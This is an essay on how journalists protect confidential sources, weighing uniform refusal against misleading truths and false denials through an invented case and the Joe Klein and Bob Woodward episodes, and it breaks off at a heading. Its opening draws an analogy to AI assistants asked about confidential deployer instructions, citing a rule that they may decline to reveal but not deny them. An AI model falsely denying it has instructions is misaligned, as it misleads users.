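# Lying or refusing to answer: how journalists protect confidential sources, and what it implies for AI assistants

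## What a reporter promises a source, and the ways to keep the promise

Journalists sometimes publish information from people they do not name, usually because the person asked for anonymity as a condition of talking and the reporter promised it. Journalists call keeping that promise "protecting a source". It is one of the oldest rules in journalism, and some reporters have gone to jail rather than break it.

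A reporter's promise to protect a source becomes harder to keep when somebody asks her directly whether a particular person was the source. She can decline to answer, lie and say no, or give one of several responses in between. Developers of AI assistants now face much the same choice, because companies that deploy an assistant often give it confidential instructions, and users ask about them. One rule written for such assistants allows them to decline to reveal the instructions but forbids them to deny having any. Reporters have faced this sort of question for generations, often in public and occasionally in front of a judge. What happened to them and their sources is evidence about how well such a rule can work.

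### What the promise covers

*Protecting our sources*, a handbook from the International Federation of Journalists, describes a duty to three parties: the informant, who may have taken a serious risk by talking; the public, which needs information that would otherwise stay hidden; and other journalists, because people who see one source betrayed are less likely to approach the next reporter. English judges have reasoned similarly. Mr Justice Morland, quoted by the legal writer Sallie Spilsbury, held that people with information of public interest should not be "deterred from coming forward by fear of exposure."

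The promise always covers the source's name and normally covers details that would lead to it. These details appear mostly in the attribution, the words in a news story that identify where its information came from. *Anonymous Sources*, a position paper by Michael Farrell for the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, gives the example of an investigating police officer who confirms an arrest. The reporter may write "a source in the police department" but should avoid even a pronoun, since "he" or "she" reduces the number of people the source could be.

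Sometimes the promise has to cover the fact that anyone spoke at all. If only three people attended a meeting, a reporter who admits that one of them talked has already come close to identifying the source.

Beyond that, the terms depend on what the two people agreed, and they can easily misunderstand each other. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends agreeing on the exact attribution, such as "a person who worked in the Clinton White House," because even seasoned reporters disagree about what "on deep background" means. (Most journalists take "off the record," by contrast, to mean that they cannot use the information at all.) The guide also recommends keeping the promise narrow, so that the reporter can still name the source where her name would ordinarily appear. For example, if she went on a trip with the president and the reporter is listing the passengers,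 her name belongs on the list, and leaving it off might draw attention to her.

In most newsrooms an editor also learns the source's name. An agreement with a source can be a binding contract, so the Ethics and Journalism Initiative advises reporters to get clearance from the most senior editor before promising never to name someone. A court may later order the reporter to name the source. According to Farrell, a reporter may be jailed for keeping the promise or sued for breaking it. In at least one case, a source lost his job after a reporter broke such a promise, sued the newspaper and won.

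Harvey Cashore, a senior editor at the Canadian investigative programme *the fifth estate*, thinks it is "almost never okay" to reveal a confidential source. He would make an exception for a source about to commit a violent crime, though he considers that case theoretical. He would still protect a source who passed on false information, because checking it was the reporter's job. A few European codes of ethics, however, release journalists from the promise when the source has lied.

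A promise of confidentiality can mean two things, and the difference affects whether a reporter might have to lie to keep it. If she tells a source "I will not publish your name," she is making a promise about her own conduct, which she can keep by staying silent. "Nobody will find out it was you" promises an outcome, and silence may not be enough to secure it. Aidan White (2016) was closer to the second promise when he wrote in *Ethics at source* that journalists must reassure sources "that their identity will be protected." A nervous source probably hears the second promise whichever one the reporter meant.

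### Six answers to "Was it Pell?"

In an invented case, a reporter named Marsh publishes a story that a city water department hid test results showing lead in the supply. Six engineers had seen the results. One of them, Pell, read them to Marsh over the phone after Marsh agreed to attribute them to "a person who has seen the results." Dunn, who runs the department, calls Marsh and asks, "Was it Pell?"

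Marsh can say, "I don't discuss my sources." This is refusal, in which she openly declines to answer. Dunn knows that she may be withholding something, but she has told him nothing false. Whether she has given Pell away depends on what she says about everybody else. If she says no when Dunn asks about the other engineers, Abbott and Crane, but refuses to answer when he asks about Pell, he can infer that Pell is the source. This is elimination questioning, in which someone asks about the candidates one by one until the denials and refusals together identify the source.

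The defence is uniform refusal, which means refusing every question of that kind, whatever the true answer is. Before he rings, Dunn thinks each of the six engineers is equally likely to be the source, so Pell's chance is one in six. If Marsh refuses whether or not the person named is her source, her refusal is no evidence either way, and Pell's chance stays at one in six. If she truthfully clears innocent people and refuses only when the person named is her source, a single refusal about Pell makes Dunn certain it was him. If she is careless and clears an innocent person about half the time, a refusal about Pell raises his chance to two in seven, or about 29%. Uniform refusal also means that Marsh cannot help Crane, even if Dunn is about to sack him for the leak.

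"I can neither confirm nor deny that" is also a refusal, though a more formal one. American government agencies say it when admitting that a record exists would itself reveal something, and a reporter can use it for the same reason. If Dunn asks Marsh whether anyone in his department talked to her, she can give this answer to avoid conceding that there was a human source at all. It is hardly more deceptive than a plain refusal, as long as she uses it every time and doesn't hint at the truth.

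The next method is the misleading truth, a literally true statement meant to make the hearer infer something false. The reporter tells Dunn, "Pell? I've never met the man." This is true because she and Pell have only spoken on the telephone, but it leads Dunn to cross Pell off his list.

Misdirection means leading others to a wrong conclusion about the source with a false trail, an altered detail or a misleading description. Marsh might leave Crane's business card where Dunn's deputy will see it, or write "she" for Pell, who is a man. Farrell advised leaving out the police officer's pronoun, which withholds a fact from readers, whereas changing it would tell them something false. Editors who care about anonymity tend to care about this difference too. The Associated Press forbids its reporters to write that someone declined to comment when that person is the anonymous source, and the Ethics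 and Journalism Initiative calls it dishonest to merge two unnamed sources into one.

Or Marsh can say, "No, it wasn't Pell." This is a false denial, which means saying that a source, fact or instruction does not exist, or is not the one asked about, while knowing otherwise. If Dunn sues and his lawyer asks Marsh about Pell while she is under oath, the same answer may be perjury, and refusing to answer may put her in contempt of court.

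The order reflects how far Marsh goes to make Dunn believe something untrue, not how much harm results. Crane could lose his job over the business card, whereas a false denial about Pell might do little harm to anyone but Dunn.

Lying is also different from deceiving. Lying is usually defined as stating something you believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. Deceiving is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, by any means. (Philosophers disagree about some cases, such as whether a speaker who expects nobody to believe her is still lying.) Each can happen without the other. If Dunn doesn't believe Marsh's "no," she has lied but deceived no one. If "I've never met the man" misleads him as she intended, she has deceived him without lying. Refusing to answer is neither, because Dunn still doesn't know the answer and knows that he doesn't.

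People who think a misleading truth is less serious than a lie can argue that Dunn draws the conclusion himself and can ask a follow-up question. If he asked, "Have you ever spoken to him on the phone?", Marsh would have to refuse to answer or lie. But she chose that sentence because it would fool him, and he ends up as wrong as if she had lied.

The one practical advantage of a false denial over refusal is that it can take Pell off the list altogether. This works only if Dunn believes Marsh wouldn't lie to him. If he knows she would say "no" about any of the six, source or not, he learns no more from her "no" than from a uniform refusal, and Pell is back at one in six. Each lie that comes to light weakens that trust in Marsh, and quite possibly in other reporters.

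### Two duties in the codes of ethics

The main codes of ethics from journalists' associations include both a duty to protect sources and a duty to be honest. In its code, SPJ (2014) tells journalists to "keep the promises they make" and to "never deliberately distort facts or context," but it does not tell them what to do if keeping a promise seems to require a false statement. The code is voluntary, and SPJ describes it as a guide to be read as a whole.

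SPJ has since revised its code. According to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), 93% of voting members approved the changes in October 2026, the first in twelve years, and source transparency was among the subjects. The revision probably does not rank the two duties. While it was still a draft, SPJ's ethics committee told commenters that the code is generally meant to make journalists recognize ethical issues, not to "solve" them. The committee left the possible consequences of granting anonymity to separate guidance.

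In Britain and Ireland, members of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) sign up to its *Code of Conduct*, under which a journalist "protects the identity of sources who supply information in confidence." The NUJ's first code, from 1936, already required members to "respect all necessary confidences regarding sources of information" (quoted in Heaney, 2020, *FREEDOM OF THE PRESS*).

The union's present honesty rules cover publishing and gathering information. Information that a journalist disseminates should be "honestly conveyed, accurate and fair," and she should obtain her material by honest and open means, unless an investigation is overwhelmingly in the public interest and the evidence can't be obtained any other way. Marsh's call with Dunn is neither publishing nor gathering. One could argue that the rules still forbid lying to protect a source, because the NUJ's drafters wrote an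 exception for deception in gathering material and none for protecting sources. One could equally argue that they needed no such exception, because their honesty rules never covered such a call.

The Global Charter of Ethics for Journalists (IFJ, 2019) comes closest to ranking truthfulness and source protection. It makes respect for the facts and for "the right of the public to truth" a journalist's first duty. Professional secrecy about sources is in article 7, and respect for freely accepted anonymity agreements is in article 14. A strict reader could take "first" to mean that truth outranks secrecy, but the truth in article 1 is owed to the public, and Dunn is an official with a grievance. Still, if he repeats Marsh's denial at a press conference, or she makes it on television, the public is misled too. Article 3 is less open to argument, since it bans falsifying any document and makes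 no exception for source protection. That would rule out at least some false trails.

The older *Declaration of rights and obligations of journalists*, which the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reproduces, states the same two duties more starkly. It requires a journalist to respect truth "whatever be the consequences to himself" and not to divulge a confidential source. The words "to himself" commit the journalist to accept the consequences of honesty when they fall on him, whereas the consequences of an honest answer about Pell would fall on Pell.

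None of these codes (in SPJ's case, the 2014 text) has a rule for when a direct question brings the two duties into conflict. Their wording also differs slightly. A reporter can "observe professional secrecy," in the IFJ's phrase, just by saying nothing. The NUJ's "protects the identity" sounds more like a result, and a reporter who has lied for a source could quote it in her defence.

### The right not to answer

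The law has dealt mainly with reporters' silence. Reporter's privilege is a limited legal right, which varies by jurisdiction, not to be forced to name a source. In the United States the starting point is *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Paul Branzburg, a reporter in Louisville, had watched two young men make hashish and promised not to identify them, and a Kentucky grand jury wanted to know who they were. The Supreme Court ruled five to four against him and two other reporters whose cases it decided with his, holding that the First Amendment's guarantee of press freedom does not excuse a reporter from testifying to a grand jury. But Justice Lewis Powell, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote a short separate opinion that favoured weighing press freedom against the duty to testify case by case, and many lower federal courts have since relied on it to recognise a qualified privilege. Many states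 have also passed shield laws, statutes of varying scope that protect reporters, but White noted that there was no federal one as of 2016. He also recalled Jonathan Randal of *The Washington Post*, who fought a subpoena from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 2002 and won limited protection for war correspondents.

Even the strongest of these protections only lets a reporter stay silent, not give a false answer, so a reporter who wants the law's help has to refuse to answer and hope that is enough. For Marsh it might be, if she has been careful since the first name she was asked about and if Dunn doesn't just sack the engineer he likes least. Real reporters have faced less orderly questioning, and some had already said too much before anyone asked about the name that mattered. Does refusing protect a source well enough that a reporter never needs to lie?

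## Joe Klein, 1996: a columnist says he would lie to protect a source

In July 1996 Joe Klein, a political columnist at *Newsweek*, said at a press conference that journalists sometimes have to lie to protect a source. He was trying to excuse months of lies about a novel he had written. He withdrew the excuse within about a year, but by then many American journalists had commented on it in print.

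### The denials

Random House published *Primary Colors* in January 1996, credited to "Anonymous". The novel follows a Southern governor, recognisably based on Bill Clinton, through a presidential campaign, and political reporters spent the winter trying to work out who had written it. The guessing helped sales. The publisher first printed 62,000 copies and had more than 1.1 million in print in the United States by July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Novel by 'Anonymous' Tied to Columnist* (1996).

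Klein told Michael Cromartie in *Anonymous No More* (1996) that a *New York Times* reporter had called him two days after his agent signed the contract for the novel, when he had written only four chapters. She asked about the novel everybody said he had written, and he replied, "What novel?" She said that people suspected him, Michael Kelly or Sidney Blumenthal, and that the other two had already said no. Klein pointed out that he worked five days a week for *Newsweek* and weekends for CBS, and asked how he could have found the time. He did have both jobs, but his answer was misleading because he had found the time anyway. When she asked for a yes or no, he said no.

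In February 1996 Klein's denials became much more emphatic. *New York* magazine had hired Donald Foster, a professor at Vassar College, to use a computer to compare the novel's prose with the suspects' writing, and Foster concluded that Klein was the author. Klein told *The New York Times*, "For God's sake, definitely, I didn't write it." On CBS he said, "It's not me. I didn't do it." When David Von Drehle, an editor at *The Washington Post*, asked whether he would stake his credibility as a journalist on his denial, Klein said he would.

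Time's *Washington Diary* (1996) also describes him publicly berating *New York*'s political columnist and questioning Foster's professionalism, although Foster was right. At the Iowa caucuses he had brought up the book himself to complain to other reporters about its unflattering portrait of a columnist like him. This misdirection probably worked quite well, because the portrait was one of the reasons people had stopped suspecting him.

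The *Post* settled the matter in July. A secondhand bookseller had offered for sale an early typescript of the novel with a few handwritten notes on it. The newspaper obtained samples of Klein's handwriting and hired Maureen Casey Owens, formerly the chief document examiner at the Chicago police crime laboratory, to compare them with the notes. She found the handwriting "absolutely consistent throughout." When the *Post* telephoned Klein with her finding on 16 July, he asked for five minutes, rang back and said, "I have no comment." He had finally refused to answer, but too late to protect his anonymity. The next day he admitted writing the book.

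### The defence and the retraction

Reporters at the press conference asked Klein how a journalist could justify his denials about the book. According to the Irish Times' *US journalists see red over 'Primary Colours'* (1996), he said there had been times as a journalist when "I had to lie to protect a source," and he put the denials in the same category. He also said he had a commitment to Random House to stay anonymous.

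By August he had told Cromartie that at the press conference he said things he "truly didn't believe, just out of defensiveness." In 1997 he told Booyeon Lee of *The Daily Pennsylvanian*, the student newspaper at his old university, that he had said yes when a reporter asked whether he would lie to protect a source. Afterwards, he said, he tried to remember ever having done it and realised that he hadn't. He said he used to answer "None of your business" when people asked him who a source was.

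The two versions of the press conference differ slightly, since Klein claimed in *The Irish Times* to have told such lies but recalled saying only that he would tell one. Either way, his retraction removes the only evidence he had offered about how reporters behave. The retraction is probably more believable than the original claim because it deprived him of an excuse, though it also let him keep saying he had never lied as a journalist.

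Klein did not retract his claim that a novelist may deny writing an anonymous book. He told Lee that this right was "absolute", and when he was reminded of his denials more than twenty years later, in a radio interview carried by KDNK, he replied, "It was an anonymous novel. That's what you do." Several conservative and liberal commentators, including William F. Buckley Jr. and Leon Wieseltier, had said something similar in 1996, arguing that the deceit followed from the decision to be anonymous. They may have been right, but a novelist's right to deny his own book would not permit a reporter to lie about her sources.

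### How other journalists judged him

The Los Angeles Times commentary *'Primary Colors': Green for Greed* (1996) gave the most direct reply to the source-protection defence. "Most reputable reporters don't lie to protect their confidential sources," it said; they refuse to name those sources. Klein could have told his colleagues that he wouldn't play the guessing game and that they were welcome to find the author themselves.

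Kevin Smith, who chaired the ethics committee of the Society of Professional Journalists, was blunter. The Harvard Crimson's *Newspeak* quoted him as saying, "Journalists are expected not to lie." Elsewhere he said that the duty to deal truthfully with people covers a journalist's personal life as well as her stories, which goes well beyond the wording of the society's 2014 code. Klein thought that he owed the truth in anything connected with his work for *Newsweek* and CBS, and that he had told it there, but he had made one of his denials on CBS.

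*Media nail author of Clinton expose* (The Independent, 1996) quotes a CBS executive's complaint: "We put him on the air saying 'No'." He said the network could not have a relationship with someone who wasn't telling the truth. Klein resigned from CBS before the end of the month.

Other critics worried about journalism as a whole. Ken Auletta, who wrote about the media for *The New Yorker*, said that "Joe fibbed, and that's not acceptable," and that Klein had handed a weapon to the enemies of the press. A *New York Times* editorial called Klein's actions "corrupt", according to *Time*. Larry Reibstein's *End of the Game* (1996), *Newsweek*'s own account of the affair, quoted the editorial's main argument that once journalists have lied, readers can always ask, "How do I know you are telling me the whole truth" this time?

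Reibstein also reported that most of the critics objected to Klein's categorical denials, but not to his anonymity or even his coy denials at the beginning. Edward Kosner, the editor of *Esquire*, thought everyone would have forgiven him if he had owned up when *New York* published Foster's analysis. So these journalists largely tolerated evasions meant to mislead, but objected to flat falsehoods, especially repeated ones.

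Tod Lindberg, an editor at *The Washington Times*, did not join in the denunciations. In *The Media's True Colors*, he argued that they would have been more honest if the critics had admitted how often reporters deceive people themselves, and his examples included "keeping their sources secret." But a reporter can keep a source secret without deceiving anyone, and Lindberg named no reporter who had lied to do it.

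### The editor who knew

Maynard Parker, the editor of *Newsweek*, had known all along that Klein wrote the book. On 12 February the magazine's "Periscope" section listed five leading candidates for the authorship, but not Klein. A week later, Parker let the magazine run an item he knew was wrong. In it, Jonathan Alter, a senior editor who did not know the secret, named Luciano Siracusano, a former speechwriter for Governor Mario Cuomo of New York, as the author.

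"I let it go because I didn't want to give the game away," he told Reibstein, adding that this was a mistake. He apologised to Alter. He had also urged Klein several times, without success, to confess or at least be less categorical. Klein explained that once he had decided to stay anonymous, "the only way to do it was to do it."

Parker may never have lied directly to anyone about the book, but what he did was arguably worse than a denial over the telephone. *Newsweek*'s readers had not asked him or Klein anything, yet they read a false answer in the magazine under the name of a journalist who believed it. Siracusano had to put up with the attention, and Alter had to worry about his own reputation. "What happened can rub off on other Newsweek columnists who tell the truth," he told Time. Richard Smith, *Newsweek*'s editor-in-chief, who had not known the secret either, agreed that the magazine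 should not have run the item.

### Was Klein protecting a source?

Klein was protecting himself, whereas a reporter who keeps a source's name secret is usually protecting someone else and can't release herself from the promise. He had chosen anonymity and could have given it up, subject to whatever he had agreed with Random House. In his *Newsweek* column, which *The Independent* reprinted as *I've seen the other side* (1996), he wrote that after Foster's analysis appeared he had been "ready to fold" until he received strong signals that the publisher wanted him to remain anonymous. The Los Angeles Times commentator doubted that a reputable publisher would have insisted on lies.

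The secret was also worth a lot of money. The cover of the April 1995 typescript already advertised "a guess-who campaign pitched to national TV, radio and print," so Random House had planned to sell the book partly as a puzzle. By July 1996 Klein stood to earn about $6 million from the book and the film rights. Dee Dee Myers, Clinton's former press secretary, said Klein had looked his friends in the eye and "lied for money."

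This is a little unfair to him. He wanted critics to judge the novel on its merits, and some reviewers later told him they could not have reviewed it the same way if they had known who wrote it. He also dreaded what fame would do to his family. When the news came out, reporters crowded around his house and he hired a policeman to guard it. But most of the reviews had appeared by the time of his most emphatic denials, and unwanted fame is a much smaller harm than the ones reporters usually worry about when protecting a source. An engineer who reveals lead in the water supply may lose her livelihood, and some sources risk prison.

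### Would a refusal have given him away?

The Los Angeles Times commentator who said Klein should have refused to answer also conceded that a "non-denial" would have led many people to conclude that he was the author. So the honest option, refusing to answer, might well have failed to keep his authorship secret.

Klein had a good example in the telephone call from *The New York Times*. After Auletta criticised him, he rang Auletta up and, by his account, the two spent an hour acting out that call, with Klein playing the reporter and Auletta playing Klein. Auletta tried one reply after another. Each time, Klein thought, the newspaper would have reported that Kelly said no, Blumenthal said no and Klein said something odd about the lox at Zabar's. (A month earlier he had written that he should have told Von Drehle "something clever – diverting." Evidently he had since lost confidence in that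 idea.)

The reporter was using elimination questioning, and invented numbers can illustrate its strength. Suppose she gave each of the three men a 25% chance of being the author and left the remaining 25% for somebody else. Once she believes Kelly's and Blumenthal's denials, the chance that it is Klein rises to 50%. If he also says no and she believes him, it falls to zero. If he refuses to answer, and she thinks he would certainly refuse if he were the author but only one time in ten if he were not, it rises to about 91%. If she knows that he refuses every question of this kind, it stays at 50%. Uniform refusal would have stopped Klein's own answer from adding to the suspicion, but it could not have undone the effect of the other men's answers.

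Klein was surprised that people believed him. He had expected his friends to laugh at his denials, which would have ended the mystery. But his reputation for honesty made the lies believable. One close friend never asked him outright whether he had written the book, assuming that he would have told the truth if he had.

A reporter protecting a source is usually in a better position than Klein was. Marsh, for example, can refuse to discuss any of the six engineers. Klein was more like Pell, a suspect answering for himself while other suspects truthfully cleared themselves. The concession is therefore more relevant to what a source might have to do when her boss asks her directly than to what a reporter has to do. It applies to a reporter mainly when she has already cleared some of the candidates. Klein's own career is mild evidence for this. He told Lee that he had been a journalist for 27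 years, and in that time "None of your business" had apparently been enough to protect his real sources.

How much lying hurt Klein is harder to assess. He resigned from CBS. He also went from senior editor to contributing editor at *Newsweek*, and *The New Yorker* hired him later that year, according to the biographical entry *Klein, Joseph 1946- (Joe Klein)*. He told Lee that he had not lost a single friend or source. If that is true, his sources did not much mind that he had lied about a novel, and a few may even have found it reassuring. The *Times* editorial was about a different harm, the loss of readers' trust in journalists generally, which none of the critics measured.

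### What surveys of journalists have found

There is little survey evidence for the critics' confident claim that good reporters don't lie for their sources. For *Predicting tolerance of journalistic deception* (2005), Seow Ting Lee surveyed 740 investigative journalists online. Those who gave weight to competition when making ethical decisions were more tolerant of deception, and television journalists were more tolerant than print journalists. The kind of organisation journalists worked for predicted their tolerance better than age, education or training in media ethics. These results concern deception in general and don't include the percentage of journalists who would lie to protect a source.

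In Nieman Reports' *Eroding Freedoms*, Lee Wilkins and Renita Coleman described another survey, of members of the association Investigative Reporters and Editors. The members found it unacceptable to fabricate information in a story but were much more willing to accept flattering people to get one. Klein's colleagues similarly forgave his coy answers but not his false ones. It is hard to guess how the surveyed journalists would have judged a lie told to Dunn about Pell, since it is neither fabrication in a story nor flattery.

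There is better evidence that journalists believe in keeping sources secret. The News Media & The Law (2005) reported a nonscientific online survey in which an overwhelming majority said journalists should be able to do this. That could mean refusing to answer, as Klein did with his sources, or lying, as Bob Woodward of *The Washington Post* did when a colleague guessed the identity of Deep Throat, his secret Watergate source, and Woodward told him he was wrong.

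## Bob Woodward's false denial about Deep Throat

Joe Klein withdrew his claim that reporters lie to protect their sources, but Bob Woodward has admitted in a book that he lied to protect one, and he named the man he lied to.

On 17 June 1972 burglars broke into the offices of the Democratic National Committee in the Watergate building in Washington. Woodward and Carl Bernstein, two young reporters at *The Washington Post*, helped connect the burglary to President Richard Nixon's staff, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. One of Woodward's sources was Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Was Deep Throat?*, Woodward and Felt met seven times between September 1972 and May 1973. An editor at the *Post* nicknamed the source Deep Throat, after a pornographic film and the phrase "deep background". The public learned Felt's name on 31 May 2005,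 when *Vanity Fair* published it with his family's approval and the *Post* confirmed it, as Michigan Public's *'Deep Throat' Revealed as Ex-FBI Official Felt* (2005) reported.

Woodward told Terry Gross in Fresh Air's *Bob Woodward and "The secret man"* (2005) that Felt had insisted that nobody know about him and that the newspaper not even mention having such a source. The reporters broke the second condition in 1974 by describing Deep Throat and the meetings in their book *All the President's Men*. Woodward had asked to name Felt in the book, and Felt had replied, "Are you crazy?" When Woodward called him after publication, Felt hung up.

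The historian Max Holland argues in *The Secret That Wasn't ... Deep Throat Exposed in 1973* that the book did little to protect Felt beyond withholding his name and agency. Within weeks, *The Washingtonian* and *The Wall Street Journal* had picked him as the most logical suspect.

### The lie to Richard Cohen

Some years after Watergate, Richard Cohen, a *Post* columnist and a friend of Woodward's, also guessed that Deep Throat was Mark Felt. Woodward's memos of what the source told him had "MF" at the top, for "my friend", and Cohen noticed that these were Felt's initials. He planned to name Felt in his column. "I lied, and insisted to Cohen that he had it wrong," Woodward wrote in *The Secret Man* (2005), in a passage quoted in The American Spectator's *Woodward*. He remembered spelling out the word "wrong" for Cohen.

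Woodward told Gross that he lied because Felt was about to stand trial. Prosecutors had charged Felt with authorising FBI break-ins at the homes of people connected with the Weather Underground, a violent radical group. Woodward thought Felt could go to prison for ten years, and that naming him as Deep Throat would damage Felt's defence that he had acted as a law enforcement officer. He decided that these risks to Felt outweighed telling his friend the truth.

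Woodward says Cohen then wrote a "very watered down" version of the column, and "understood" when Woodward eventually apologised. This is Woodward's own description of the apology, though Cohen may well have been that forgiving.

### Clues that pointed away from Felt

Critics have accused Woodward of several smaller deceptions, and the evidence for them is weaker.

Deep Throat smokes in *All the President's Men*, but Felt had given up smoking in the 1940s. Timothy Noah, who followed the mystery for years in his *Slate* column, said on WNYC Studios' *Deep Dealings* that either the reporters had added the cigarettes as misdirection or Felt had been sneaking them. Noah evidently believed the reporters had added them, but this is an inference. Woodward may instead have misremembered, since he took no notes during the meetings.

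People began using the detail to test suspects almost immediately. *Deeper Into Deep Throat*, published in Washingtonian in 1974, describes a phone call in which the writer asked Felt what kind of cigarettes he smoked. Felt didn't smoke. The writer then asked whether he was Deep Throat, and Felt answered, "it was not I and it is not I."

William Gaines, a former *Chicago Tribune* reporter, investigated Deep Throat's identity with his journalism students at the University of Illinois. They found a 1973 *Post* story in which Woodward and Bernstein attributed a quotation to a "White House" source. *All the President's Men* attributes a similar one to Deep Throat. Felt never worked at the White House, so if the quotation in the newspaper was his, the attribution was false. That would be more serious than an invented cigarette, because readers rely on attributions to judge how much a source could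 know. But two people may have told the reporters much the same thing. The students also read an early draft of the book in which the reporters falsely said they had no FBI sources, a claim they cut before publication.

Woodward does not dispute saying that the source was outside the "intelligence community". He told J. Anthony Lukas this in a 1989 *Playboy* interview, according to Slate's *Was Fred Fielding Deep Throat?* (2003). When Gross suggested that he had lied, Woodward said that he had been working on a book about the CIA and was thinking of agencies like it. He conceded that "technically, the FBI is" part of the intelligence community, but he thought it had done little intelligence work at the time. By his own account, his answer was technically false but true in the narrower sense he had in mind. Noah didn't accept this. The FBI had been notorious for spying on Americans, and he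 pointed out that Woodward himself had recently written about it as an intelligence agency.

Woodward also told people that certain suspects were not Deep Throat. The American Spectator complained that his general silence had left many innocent people under suspicion, but acknowledged that he occasionally cleared former Nixon officials who had political ambitions. One alleged case is doubtful. John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, wrote that Woodward had privately assured Ronald Reagan's staff in 1981 that the source was not Fred Fielding. Fielding had been Dean's deputy, and Reagan was about to appoint him White House counsel. Dean had heard the story from Fielding, but Noah doubted it, partly because the *Post* reported the appointment and the rumour about Fielding without saying that anyone had cleared him.

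Clearing Fielding would not have deceived anyone, because he wasn't the source. It would have been kind to him, but it would also have made Felt slightly easier to find.

### Felt's answer under oath

Felt lied about being Deep Throat far more than Woodward did. According to History News Network, in February 1973, while still meeting Woodward, Felt wrote an FBI memo dismissing the *Post*'s stories as "fiction and half truths" mixed with some real leaks. He also ordered an investigation into the latest story, which was in effect a search for himself. In 1999 Noah telephoned him and asked whether it would be so terrible to be Deep Throat. Slate's *The Final Word on Deep Throat (So Far)* reports that Felt replied, "It would be terrible," because leaking would have been contrary to his duty as a loyal FBI employee.

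Felt may also have lied under oath. CBS News' *'Deep' Secrets In Woodward Book* summarises Woodward's account of a 1976 grand jury hearing at which Stanley Pottinger, a Justice Department official, questioned Felt. A grand juror asked Felt whether he was Deep Throat, and he said, "No." Pottinger reminded him that he was under oath and offered to have the question withdrawn, since it was outside the scope of the investigation. Felt, flushed, quickly asked him to withdraw it. Pottinger realised that Felt was Deep Throat but kept it to himself because he did not think it was his place to expose a reporter's source.

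CounterPunch (2005) published a different version, told by someone who had heard it from a friend at the hearing. In this version, Felt's face "just collapsed", and before he had said anything, the prosecutor told him he did not have to answer.

The two accounts agree that a juror asked the question and that Felt's reaction was revealing, but they disagree about whether he answered it. Woodward's version is probably better because it is more detailed and names the questioner, though he wasn't in the room either. Even if Felt did say no, it might not have been perjury, which requires a false statement to be material. Pottinger thought the question had nothing to do with his inquiry.

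Any denial by Felt that he was Deep Throat was a source lying about himself. Woodward told Gross that lawyers in a civil suit had tried to make the reporters disclose their sources, but that to his knowledge the government never had. He also said he would go to jail to protect a source. His lie to Cohen is therefore poor evidence that he would have lied to a judge.

### Ten suspects

Invented numbers make Woodward's options easier to compare. Suppose a columnist knows that one of ten officials was a reporter's source and gives each a 1 in 10 chance.

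As with Marsh and the six engineers, refusing to comment on any of the officials leaves each one as likely to be the source as before, while clearing all the innocent ones reveals the source. Clearing only some of them still narrows the search. If the reporter truthfully clears four of ten equally likely officials and refuses to comment on the other six, the chance that each of those six is the source rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6.

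She can also lie. Suppose the columnist asks only about the real source, and she says no. If he believes her, that person's chance of being the source falls to zero, and the chance for each of the nine innocent officials rises to 1 in 9. But if he thinks she always says no to a wrong guess, and responds to a right one by lying half the time and refusing to answer the other half, her "no" leaves the real source's chance at 1 in 19.

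| What the reporter does | The source's chance | Each remaining innocent's chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses to discuss all ten | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Truthfully clears four, refuses on six | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Truthfully clears nine, refuses on the source | Certain | None remain |
| Falsely clears the source and is fully believed | 0 | 1 in 9 |
| Falsely clears the source and is half trusted | 1 in 19 | 2 in 19 |

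The chances add up to 100%, so a lie that clears the source must increase suspicion of other people. The increase looks small, from 10% to about 11% each, but a columnist who believes the lie is wrongly certain that the source is one of the nine innocent officials. Real suspicion is also rarely spread evenly, and most of it will probably fall on whoever looks guiltiest among them. Truthfully clearing some officials can be even worse for the remaining innocent ones. If the reporter clears four, the chance for each of the other five innocent officials rises from 10% to about 17%.

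Uniform refusal also can't reduce a suspicion the questioner already has. Cohen suspected Felt in particular. Suppose the initials had made him 70% sure that Felt was Deep Throat. A uniform refusal would have left him 70% sure, which might have been enough for a column. If Woodward usually told people when their guesses were wrong, refusing would have made Cohen even more sure.

There is some evidence that Woodward had a habit of ruling out suspects. Talking Points Memo's *Okay heres a question* noted that he had ruled out a few over the years but had just declined to rule out Patrick Buchanan, a former Nixon speechwriter. The blog's author asked readers whether Woodward had ever declined to rule out anyone else. Buchanan wasn't Deep Throat, but because Woodward had cleared other people, his refusal to clear Buchanan looked like a hint.

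So a false denial protects a source better than refusing to answer when the questioner strongly suspects the right person, is about to act on that suspicion, and trusts the reporter not to lie. All three were probably true of Cohen. The denial harmed Cohen, his readers, and anyone else who looked like a plausible Deep Throat.

Gaines's students came to suspect Fred Fielding through a process of elimination. Over eight semesters, they read more than 16,000 pages of FBI reports. They ruled out the FBI because of the "White House" quotation. That left 39 living men on the White House's lists of senior staff, and the students removed anyone who had been away at the wrong time, didn't drink or didn't smoke. Seven remained, including Buchanan. He sent one of the students a note saying that he had given up smoking in February 1972 and had no motive, and most of the class believed him. In April 2003,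 Gaines announced at the Watergate Hotel that Deep Throat was Fielding.

Gaines had relied on Woodward's honesty. He told Feldstein (2004), in *Who is Deep Throat?*, that Woodward "might be vague or misleading" about the source but would "not be untruthful". History News Network reported that after Felt came forward, Gaines complained that discrepancies in the reporters' accounts, including the one about the cigarettes, had misled his class. Noah was misled too. For years he had favoured the theory that the source worked at the FBI, but by 2003 the *Playboy* denial and the "White House" attribution had persuaded him that the theory was probably wrong, and he found Gaines's case for Fielding attractive.

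Fielding had denied being Deep Throat, but that did him little good. In 1997, Woodward had said people could assume that the source "was not truthful with colleagues and family members" (Watergate.info, *Bob Woodward Says Deep Throat Is Still Alive*, 1997). Gaines concluded that "in order to be 'Deep Throat,' you have to deny" it, according to the Illinois News Bureau. Woodward's remark was true, but it gave people a reason to dismiss a denial even from someone who wasn't the source. As a practising lawyer, Fielding could have lost clients who thought he leaked secrets. Woodward doesn't deserve all the blame, since Nixon's former chief of staff had accused Fielding in 1978 and Gaines chose to hold a press conference.

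### The critics and the defence

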